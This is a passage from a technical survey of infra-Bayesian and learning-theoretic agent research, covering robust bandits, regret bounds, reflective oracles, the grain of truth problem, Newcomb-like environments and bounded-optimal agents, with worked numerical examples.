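An agent that applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in its set may abandon a good plan partway through. Suppose a ball is drawn that is red with probability 1/3 and otherwise black or yellow, with unknown probabilities. If the ball is yellow, the agent receives 1 immediately. If not, the agent learns this and bets on red or black, and a correct bet pays 1. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3, because the plan wins unless the ball is red. Planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3, because the probability of yellow may be zero.

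The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the agent now prefers to bet on red.

The infra-Bayesian rule avoids the reversal by recording, for each distribution, the value in the branches that the observation ruled out. If black had probability b, the yellow branch was worth 2/3 − b. A bet on black is then worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 for every b. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the record adds the same amount to every option, so the agent chooses as a Bayesian would.

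### Learning with infinitely many arms

Robust bandits with a few arms need no new algorithm. Exp3, a standard method for bandits with adversarial rewards, earns nearly as much as the best single arm in hindsight, and that arm earns at least the guaranteed value. In the two-armed case, Exp3's average reward per round would approach 0.9 if arm A kept yielding that much. But Exp3's regret grows with the number of arms, and many problems have infinitely many arms.

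In Kosoy's example, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a small city. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and other traffic crosses both roads. The number of leisure trips has an unknown but fixed mean. Their split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis specifies the mean number of leisure trips and of crossing trips, but not how the leisure trips are split.

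Let these means be 1 and 0.5 in suitable units. If every light lasts one minute, total waiting time under Kosoy's formula is 0.5 however the residents divide between the beach and the cinema. Halving the red light for beach traffic cuts the total to 0.38 if everyone goes to the beach, but raises it to 0.54 if everyone goes to the cinema. The equal setting therefore has the lower worst-case total, and the algorithm can learn this without predicting where people will go.

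Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic in the same way as UCRL2. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm. It repeats the arm until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially, then chooses again. For T rounds its regret is at most about

R · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T / S

ignoring logarithms and a term that does not grow with T. Z is the dimension of the hypothesis class, and W is the number of independent constraints that a hypothesis places on the average outcome. R measures how unevenly the constraints respond to changes in the hypothesis. If the class also satisfies a gap condition, regret grows only as log T.

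S measures the angle at which the constraints meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible average outcomes fill a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis confines them to a line that passes 0.99 from the centre. The part of the line inside the disc extends 0.14 to either side of its midpoint. Moving the line outwards by 0.009 cuts this to 0.045, so a small error about the hypothesis can cause a much larger error about the worst case. Kosoy proves that any bound in terms of these parameters must get worse as S shrinks and as R and Z grow.

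The constraints must also be equalities, such as "leisure trips average 1". Inequalities like "A yields at least 0.8" cause no problems with two arms, but they can make learning very slow with infinitely many. In one of Kosoy's examples, the arms form a sphere in D dimensions and each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to an inequality. Regret then grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.9 when D = 21.

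### A robust measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy extended the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how well a learner can trade reward for information, to hypotheses made of credal sets. Their framework includes episodic reinforcement learning, with each policy as an arm and each episode as a round.

The coefficient depends on which hypotheses the learner's current estimate does not rule out, and with credal sets this relation is asymmetric. An estimate that A yields exactly 0.8 is fully consistent with the hypothesis that A yields at least 0.7, because the hypothesis allows that case. But an estimate that A yields at least 0.7 is not consistent with the hypothesis that A yields exactly 0.8.

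This creates a problem that the classical theory does not have. Suppose A always gives a reward of 0.8 while the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction has no error relative to the true hypothesis "at least 0.7", yet the learner overestimates its reward in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore bound both the error relative to the true hypothesis and the total overestimate of reward.

An estimator modelled on a prediction market limits both the prediction error and the overestimate of reward. Each hypothesis becomes a bettor with starting wealth, and one extra bettor profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets the market's predictions so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the predictions kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep winning until it held more than the total wealth, which is impossible. With 1,000 hypotheses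 and a failure probability of 0.01, the total error, in squared Hellinger distance, stays below about 12.2 however long the run lasts. Over a million rounds, the total overestimate of reward stays below about 4,700.

Regret is then at most 2T times the coefficient, plus the overestimate and a small allowance for failure. If the coefficient shrinks as some power of the permitted error, and good enough estimation is possible, a learner can achieve regret of order T^c for some c < 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no learner can achieve this. The bounds are loose. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as the square root of the error, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound is about T^(1/2).

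For bandits with linear constraints, the new bound replaces Z² with Z. The other application is to robust MDPs, in which each state and action has a set of possible transition probabilities. Suppose the probability that a working machine breaks can vary each time between 0.05 and 0.2. With γ = 0.9, an owner who always repairs is guaranteed a value of at least 8.47, compared with 9.17 when the probability was known to be 0.1.

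When the total reward in each episode is suitably bounded by 1, Appel and Kosoy's regret bound over T episodes is about √(H²S³AT), where S, A and H are again the numbers of states, actions and steps. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) but depended less on the number of states. For 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better only after about 50 million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret in this setting.

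### An efficient algorithm

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time learner with √T regret for a class of robust bandits with linear constraints. The arms form one ball, the possible outcomes form another, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm x to the average outcome y. These equations must not be too close to tangent to the outcome ball.

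Their simpler algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3). It joins 1, the arm and the average outcome into a single vector (1, x, y). The equations confine these vectors to a flat subspace L, which the learner does not know. The learner approximates L from the inside with an ellipsoid and divides its T rounds into blocks of n:

1. **Start small.** The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1/√n around zero, too small to contain any vector (1, x, y).
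2. **Choose an arm.** For each arm, the learner treats as possible only those average outcomes whose vectors lie inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has none, it plays that arm. Otherwise it plays the arm with the best worst case over the outcomes it treats as possible.
3. **Play the block.** It plays the arm n times and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n.
4. **Compare.** If the new vector lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid in that direction. Otherwise it leaves the ellipsoid alone.

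The method is optimistic because the ellipsoid leaves out bad outcomes that the opponent has not yet used. The learner doesn't need to know about these outcomes unless the opponent uses them.

Every stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them. A block that ends in a stretch can lose up to n. In any other block the average outcome was among those the learner had allowed for, so the reward per round falls short of the benchmark by at most about 1/√n, and the block loses about √n. With T/n blocks in all, regret is at most about

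n log n + T/√n.

Choosing n = T^(2/3) balances the two terms. For a million rounds, this means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds each, and each term is about 10,000 if we ignore constants and logarithms.

Fixed blocks waste time, because a few rounds may be enough to show that an arm is bad. The faster algorithm considers every outcome but penalises those far outside the ellipsoid. It multiplies the number of rounds in the block by the squared distance of the average outcome, as measured by the ellipsoid, and ends the block as soon as the product reaches 1. There are again logarithmically many blocks. Each adds about √T to the regret, and the remaining error adds about 1/√T per round, so total regret is about √T. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement when they gave it their notes.

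Choosing the arm is the hard part of the computation because it requires maximising a minimum. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single quadratic problem with few constraints. A known algorithm solves such problems to any required accuracy in polynomial time.

Any of three small changes to the setting makes the problem NP-hard: replacing the outcome ball with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes), letting the arms fill a general polytope, or letting the constraints involve products of the hypothesis, the arm and the outcome. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. The simplex result is the most serious limitation because finite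 lists of outcomes are so common.

### First experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

In their next test, one arm succeeded with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chose both probabilities afresh each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of success. At worst, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, its chance of success in a round is 0.3 lower than the first arm would give. An agent that always plays the first arm can fall short by 0.5. Each Bayesian agent was certain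 of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the intervals would have picked the second.

A third test involved learning. One arm succeeded with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better-looking arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent used an ordinary prior for which arm was which, but a credal set for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents put a prior on that too. These are results for agents that always took the action that looked best:

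| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe at each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull loses 9.6 on average, so in risky worlds the median infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once and then avoided it. In safe worlds, the same caution made it play the worse arm almost every time. Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

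The experiment tests robustness to a bad prior, not nonrealizability, because the Bayesian agents' hypothesis classes contained the true world in every run. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds.

### Pessimism and the choice of sets

The loss of 39.6 in safe worlds illustrates the most common objection to worst-case reasoning, which is that an agent that plans for the worst may do nothing useful, like the pessimist with two buttons. Suppose saving money is worth 10 if life goes on and 0 if a meteor strikes, while spending it on a party is worth 2 if life goes on and 1 if a meteor strikes. If the agent's set allows any probability of a meteor, the worst case is 0 for saving and 1 for the party, so the agent holds the party. If the set allows only probabilities up to 1%, the worst-case expected value is 9.9 for saving and 1.99 for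 the party, so the agent saves.

Part of the answer is that some disasters don't affect the agent's choice. If everything is worth 0 once the meteor strikes, every policy has zero regret under a hypothesis on which it certainly strikes, so the agent's other hypotheses determine what it should do. The agent can also treat "meteor" and "no meteor" as separate hypotheses with an ordinary prior over them, and use credal sets only for what it cannot quantify. If it then gives the meteor a 1% probability, it again chooses to save. Neither answer helps when the disaster is inside a credal set and some actions make it slightly less bad, as the party does.

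The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on who chooses the sets. For the traffic problem, Kosoy suggests starting with an ordinary model or simulation. The parameters that stay roughly constant define the hypothesis, and the opponent controls those that change unpredictably. In a medical example, a doctor knows from studies how often two of a patient's symptoms appear under each treatment, up to a few constants that vary between patients. A third symptom is poorly understood, so the hypotheses leave its probability unspecified.

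*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring the sets from data, using several training sets gathered under different conditions. This replaces some of the modeller's judgement, but future conditions may still fall outside the range of past ones. In a robust bandit, the learner finds out which hypothesis holds, but someone else has to supply the class of hypotheses. If A can fall to 0.3 and every hypothesis puts it at 0.4 or more, none of them is true and the guarantee no longer applies. A hypothesis that allows any outcome is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. Appel and Kosoy describe realizability as a much weaker assumption in this theory, but it is still needed.

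### Would a broader prior do?

A Bayesian might reply that the misled agents had bad priors, and for any one decision this is often right. An agent certain that A yields 0.4 also plays B. In the third experiment, once an agent knows which arm succeeds more often, playing that arm gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian therefore avoids the arm whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. The agents that failed had started with that probability at 1%, and starting at even odds would have been enough to prevent the failure.

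However, no single prior can reproduce all of an infra-Bayesian agent's choices. An agent that pays at most $40 for either bet on Ellsberg's second urn behaves as if red had probability 0.4 when it bets on red and 0.6 when it bets on black. A committed Bayesian will call that a mistake, so only those who find such caution reasonable will accept this argument.

The argument from computation does not depend on that. A precise prior has to give probabilities to the rain, the films, the drivers' moods, and every way these might respond to the agent's actions. An agent with limited computing power cannot use a prior that covers all of this, and if it leaves something out, it may end up like the firm with the rain records. The credal version of the firm's hypothesis needs only one number. It is not yet clear whether this saves enough computation to matter in rich environments. The one efficient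 algorithm with √T regret covers a narrow class of bandits, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the provable guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners in general "pretty weak".

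## Environments that contain other agents

Other agents are among the hardest parts of the world to model. They can be as complex as the learner, and they change as they learn. They also remember what the learner did, which alone is enough to make the usual regret bounds fail.

Suppose Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma for T rounds. In each round, both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Alice's rewards are as follows, and Bob's mirror them:

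| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 5 | 1 |

Alice considers two hypotheses. Either Bob always cooperates, or he plays "grim trigger", cooperating until Alice defects and then defecting forever. She can't tell them apart without defecting. Suppose she first defects in round t and keeps defecting. If Bob always cooperates, she should have defected from the start, and her regret is 2(t − 1). If he plays grim trigger, she should have waited until the last round, and her regret is 2(T − t). These regrets add up to 2(T − 1), so at least one is T − 1 or more, and no learner has sublinear regret under both hypotheses. Under grim trigger, defecting is a trap because Bob remembers it, and restarting the game doesn't remove the trap unless Bob also forgets.

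### What hindsight regret leaves out

Exp3 and similar algorithms meet a weaker standard, which compares the learner with the best single action against the moves that the opponent actually made. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns Alice 2 more than cooperating when Bob cooperates and 1 more when he defects, so each round in which she cooperates adds at least 1 to her regret. To keep her regret sublinear, she has to defect in nearly every round. Against grim trigger, this earns her about 1 per round, when cooperating would earn 3. Her regret does not include this loss, because it is calculated with Bob's moves held fixed, even though her own defection caused them. Two such learners end up defecting against each other almost all the time, and each has almost no regret.

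In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to retrospective learning. A model-free learner adjusts its policy to do well on past data, but the other agents are learning too, so their past behavior is a poor guide to what they will do next. Meulemans and colleagues want agents to predict how the others will change and to plan for that.

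### The grain of truth problem

A Bayesian agent can learn to predict other agents if its hypothesis class contains their policies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a known, infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing policy alone. The result assumes that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it assigns positive probability to the policies the others actually follow.

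The difficulty is to satisfy this for all players at once. In the definition given by Wyeth and colleagues, a class of policies and a class of games contain a grain of truth if two conditions hold for every player, every game in the class, and every choice of the other players' policies from the class:

1. Any event that the player's beliefs rule out has probability zero in the environment made up of the game and the other players.
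2. Some policy that is Bayes-optimal for those beliefs belongs to the class of policies.

A mixture that gives every member of the class some weight satisfies the first condition. The second is harder to satisfy because the best response to uncertainty about a class of policies is usually more complicated than any policy in the class.

One small class that works consists of the policies that cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Once either player has defected, both expect the other to defect forever, so the best reply is to defect forever too, and that policy is in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the class stops working if it also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose Alice has defected because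 she feared that Bob was about to, and now thinks he might play tit-for-tat. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, defecting forever is worth 10. Cooperating for two rounds, and continuing only if Bob cooperates in the second, is worth 27 if he plays tit-for-tat and 8.1 if he defects forever. She should try this if she gives tit-for-tat a probability above about 0.1, but no policy in the class does this after a defection.

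Adding Alice's new policy to the class is not enough, because Bob must then allow for it, which changes his best reply, and Alice must allow for that change in turn. Simulation fails for a similar reason. If Alice's program predicts Bob by running his program, and his predicts Alice by running hers, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. AIXI has the same problem, because it assumes a computable environment, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable.

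### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) replaces simulation with the kind of oracle that Wyeth and colleagues later used for Self-AIXI. A program queries the oracle with (M, x, p) to find out whether program M, given input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

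Allowing the oracle to answer at random in some cases prevents contradictions. For example, a program can ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong either way. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case.

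Leike and his co-authors use a hypothesis class of all environments that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can compute. They show that the Bayesian mixture over this class is also in the class, as is an optimal policy. To choose between two actions with values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, they construct a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2. The agent queries the oracle on whether this probability is above one half, and takes the first action if the answer is yes. With values of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle returns yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may return either answer, because both actions are optimal. An agent that compared two equal values itself might compute ever more digits without ever determining that they were equal.

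No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that for at least one such oracle, a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right answers. The program can't determine how close any given estimate is.

Bayesian agents may still fail if they do not know the game. In matching pennies, Alice wins a round if the two coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give both players dogmatic priors that keep each of them on a fixed policy. Alice repeats heads, heads, tails, and Bob always plays heads. Bob wins a third of the rounds. He could win all of them by playing the opposite of Alice's pattern, but his prior keeps him from trying. If the agents use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of the best reply to the others goes to 1.

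The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, or what they lose before they reach it. Once Bob has started to punish Alice for a defection, her best reply is to defect forever, so two agents stuck in mutual defection are consistent with the theorem.

### Must everyone share an oracle?

There are many reflective oracles, and the theorems require all the agents to use the same one. Suppose Alice and Bob walk toward each other on a narrow path, and each steps to their own left or right, matching what the oracle predicts the other will probably do. One reflective oracle can predict that both will go left, and another that both will go right, because either prediction comes true if both agents act on it. If Alice uses the first oracle and Bob the second, each predicts the other wrongly and they collide. Kosoy objects that assuming a shared oracle amounts to assuming that someone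 designed all the agents to be compatible.

Wyeth and colleagues accept that this assumption is hard to justify for separate agents, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of one culture or parts of a single mind.

The 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues mainly completes the theory. It gives the first full proof that Bayesian players with a reflective oracle meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in known repeated games, and shows that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian. It also explains why earlier impossibility theorems do not apply. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had argued that rational players of matching pennies randomise only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, and that adding a tiny random amount to the rewards almost always destroys such ties. But a player that doesn't randomise is either unpredictable to the other or exploitable by it. Wyeth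 and colleagues reply that their class excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards. Also, when a program might never halt, the oracle can assign the missing probability in different ways, which leaves enough freedom to make the two values exactly equal. The equilibrium therefore depends on how the oracle assigns this probability. Another oracle could assign it differently, so the assumption that players share an oracle is hard to drop.

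Researchers disagree about whether this work solves the problem. Wyeth and colleagues present their result as a general solution. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak still called the problem open, because they want a natural class of policies that contains its own learner.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded Bayesian agents, which consider possible "universes" rather than possible environments, as AIXI does. Each universe generates the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent's own choice is evidence about the universe it is in, including the other agents in it.

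Suppose Alice plays the prisoner's dilemma once and believes with probability c that Bob is an exact copy of her, who will do whatever she does. If he is not a copy, he cooperates with probability one half. Her expected payoff is 3c + 1.5(1 − c) if she cooperates and c + 3(1 − c) if she defects, so she should cooperate if c is above about 0.43. An agent that treats Bob's move as independent of its own always defects, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever Bob does.

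An agent that prefers simple hypotheses has some reason to expect other agents to resemble it, since a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They also prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. In such an equilibrium, copies of the same program can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

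The result depends on evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own action as evidence about the world and chooses the action with the best expected outcome given that evidence. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, so an agent following it defects even against a twin. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential theory partly because it allows more ways to reach cooperation and partly because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Neither reason would persuade someone who thinks that only causes should matter.

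To supply the grain of truth, they extend reflective oracles to universes and also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This oracle answers queries about the predictions of one universal mixture, which averages over programs that can call the oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it can't assign the probability of not halting to arbitrary outputs. However, it requires all agents to share a single prior, which demands even more coordination between them than a reflective oracle does, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

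### Environments that predict the agent

Another agent may predict what the learner will do and respond before the learner acts. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The learner can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the learner to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

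If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take one box average $990,000 and agents that take both average $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. But the contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. The standard definition of an environment cannot express this dispute, because it lets observations depend only on the history and the action, and here they also depend on the agent's policy.

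Bell and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in such environments in 2021. According to Aryal and colleagues, Bell's group proved that learners that estimate the values of actions can converge only to "ratifiable" policies and may fail to reach the optimal one. A policy is ratifiable if no other action would do better than the ones it takes, given how the environment responds to that policy.

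Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent's policy with separate random numbers, and puts $1 million in the box if the copy takes one box. A learner that takes one box 95% of the time finds the box full 95% of the time, whichever choice it makes. It averages $950,000 when it takes one box and $951,000 when it takes both, so it shifts toward taking both. The box is then full less often, but taking both still earns $1,000 more on average than taking one, so only taking both is ratifiable. If the learner keeps exploring 5% of the time, it ends up earning about $51,000 per round instead of $950,000.

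Copies of a learner can have the same trouble with each other. If two copies each cooperate 95% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma but explore independently, cooperating earns 2.85 on average and defecting earns 4.8, so both gradually learn to defect. If they use the same random numbers, they always act alike, so cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, and even a simple learner learns to cooperate.

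### The predictor as an opponent

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the predictor directly if the arms of a robust bandit are whole policies. The imagined opponent picks a distribution from the credal set after the agent chooses its policy, so it can respond to the policy just as a predictor does. If the hypothesis is that the predictor is right at least 99% of the time, the set for "take one box" contains every distribution in which the opaque box is full with probability at least 0.99, and the set for "take both" contains every distribution in which that probability is at most 0.01. The worst-case expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box. Aryal and colleagues report that their infra-Bayesian agent finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem.

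The agent learns to take one box largely because it treats policies as arms. An ordinary bandit learner that committed to one of the two policies before each prediction and compared their average rewards would also learn to take one box. Credal sets also let the agent leave the predictor's accuracy unspecified, but this can make it take one box for a poor reason. If it knows only that the accuracy is at least 1%, taking one box guarantees an average of $10,000, while taking both guarantees only $1,000, because the worst case for taking both is a perfect predictor. If the accuracy is actually 1%, taking both would have averaged $991,000.

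### Guarantees for several learners

The strongest guarantee without a shared oracle is for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each learner can use the hypothesis that its opponent may do anything the rules allow. This is true of any opponent, so the grain of truth problem does not arise. In matching pennies, a learner with low regret under this hypothesis wins at least about half the rounds in the long run, so two such learners each win about half, which is the equilibrium value. Kosoy notes that two infra-Bayesian learners that can randomise similarly converge to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with states, if their hypothesis classes contain the corresponding hypotheses.

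In other games this approach guarantees little. The most Alice can guarantee herself in the prisoner's dilemma is 1 per round, which she already gets from mutual defection.

Claims about how agents could reach better outcomes are mostly conjectures. One of Kosoy's proposals starts with exact copies of an agent playing different roles in a game. Each copy chooses a policy for all the roles at once, so the best policy maximises the average of the roles' rewards, weighted by the prior probability of being in each role. She hopes to extend this to similar agents with different goals or priors, but has not proved that it works.

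Another conjecture relies on players who make mistakes. Suppose γ = 0.99 and each player chooses between tit-for-tat and always defecting. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat earns 99 in total and defecting earns 100. Against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat earns 300 and defecting earns 104. Tit-for-tat is the better choice if the other player uses it with probability above about 0.5%. If players choose better strategies more often but not always, and losing one round's payoff hardly affects their choice, some will try tit-for-tat, and mutual defection is no longer stable. Kosoy conjectures that if such players are very patient and their strategies need only finite memory, every equilibrium of their repeated games approaches an outcome that cannot be improved for everyone at once.

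## Limits on computation

Limited memory sometimes helps agents. If two players with unlimited reasoning power know that their prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. But if the players are finite machines, each with fewer states than some exponential function of the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists, according to a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman that Russell and Subramanian cite in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

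For a single learner, limited computation is usually an obstacle, and most of the theorems so far ignore it.

### Few samples, fast planning, fast learning

A learner needs experience, computation to plan in a known environment, and further computation to turn its data into a good policy for an unknown one. An environment can require little of two of these and a lot of the third.

To solve the password game, an agent needs many samples but little computation, because it can simply try passwords in turn. In chess, a player needs little experience to learn the rules, which fit on a page, but planning is hard because nobody can search every line of play to the end.

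Learning to break a code can be slow even when it requires few samples and little planning. In an example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter's account of AIXI, an agent has to decrypt messages sent with the RSA cipher, whose public key is the product of two large primes. Suppose that each hypothesis specifies a pair of primes. Decryption is quick under any one hypothesis, and a single observation of the public key determines which hypothesis is true. But to find that hypothesis, the agent must factor the key, and no published method can do this in a practical time if the primes are large enough. If the hypotheses specify only the public key, the agent faces the same difficulty in planning rather than in learning.

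Most realistic environments have so many states that even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is too slow. Twenty objects with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states. At a billion states per second, one sweep of value iteration would take about 3,000 years. A practical agent therefore has to exploit some structure in its environment.

An agent with enough memory for a compact model of its environment might still not have enough for an optimal policy. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore) shows that some compactly described MDPs have optimal policies too large to write down in polynomial space, unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong) finds a possible ranking in which the model is easiest to represent, the optimal policy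 is harder, and the optimal value function is hardest.

### AIXI with a time limit

AIXI can be made computable by admitting only environment programs of at most l bits that run within time t. Hutter shows that the resulting agent takes about 2^l times as long as an agent that knows the true environment and plans by brute force. He considers the agent useless in practice even without this factor, because a chess program that plans by brute force in a reasonable time plays very badly.

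His alternative, AIXItl, searches through policies instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action at every step, together with a claim about how much reward it will earn. The agent works as follows:

1. It goes through every string of a fixed length L and keeps those that prove, for some program, that the program never claims more than its true expected reward under AIXI's prior.
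2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. At each step, it runs every remaining program on the history for time t. A program that does not finish counts as claiming zero.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

Without the proofs, the agent would always choose a program that reported the maximum expected reward. The agent can't check these reports directly, because the true expected reward is an uncomputable average over infinitely many possible environments. But a program can establish a lower bound by running some of those environments for a while and adding up the reward it finds.

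Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length, time and proof. Each step takes time of order 2^l · t. For programs of 1,000 bits, about as long as a sentence of text, 2^l is around 10³⁰¹. The search for proofs before the first step takes time of order L² · 2^L, which is usually far longer, since a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. Hutter later removed the factor of 2^l from the running time, but his method has an even larger fixed delay.

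The theorem also concerns claimed rewards, which may be far below actual ones. Suppose one program would earn 8 but only 3 can be proved, while another would earn 5 and all 5 can be proved. AIXItl follows the second. It may also switch programs halfway through a plan, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game. Taylor made much the same objection to advisors who have to take over from an agent.

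### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian start from the machine. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l∗ = arg max over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E)

where L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the average utility of running l on M in a given distribution E of environments. The time the program spends thinking counts, because the environment keeps changing in the meantime.

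Perfect rationality requires an agent to take the best action at every moment, which often no program can do. A chess program that searches to the end of the game finds the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Choosing the best way to deliberate about each move doesn't solve the problem, since making that choice also takes time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, 2 to the power of about 67 million, so at least one of them must have the best expected tournament score. Running such a program is a standard that the machine can meet, although nobody knows which program it is.

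Their example is a mail sorter that must read an address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the best program runs the slowest procedure and scores 0.7. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time and averages 0.21, while the 5-second procedure averages 0.25.

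The sorter can also run several procedures in sequence and use the best answer it has when time runs out. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware, at the letter rate where both performed best.

Exact optimality depends on every detail of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some fixed k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine, provided the environment is complex enough. One program can meet this standard for every possible deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, doubling each time. For any deadline d of at least 1 second, the first run that lasts d or longer takes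 less than 2d, and all the runs up to the end of that one take less than 4d. A machine four times faster therefore produces an answer as good as the best for d in time.

Bounded optimality leaves the search for a program to the designer, who can do it in advance. The theorems show how to do this search when the designer has a short list of ready-made procedures. For an agent in a rich environment, the definition describes the program the designer wants but gives no practical way to find it.

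### A prior that is broad and tractable

Kosoy looks for a class of hypotheses that makes the search manageable. She calls the goal a frugal universal prior, and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she asks that it have these properties:

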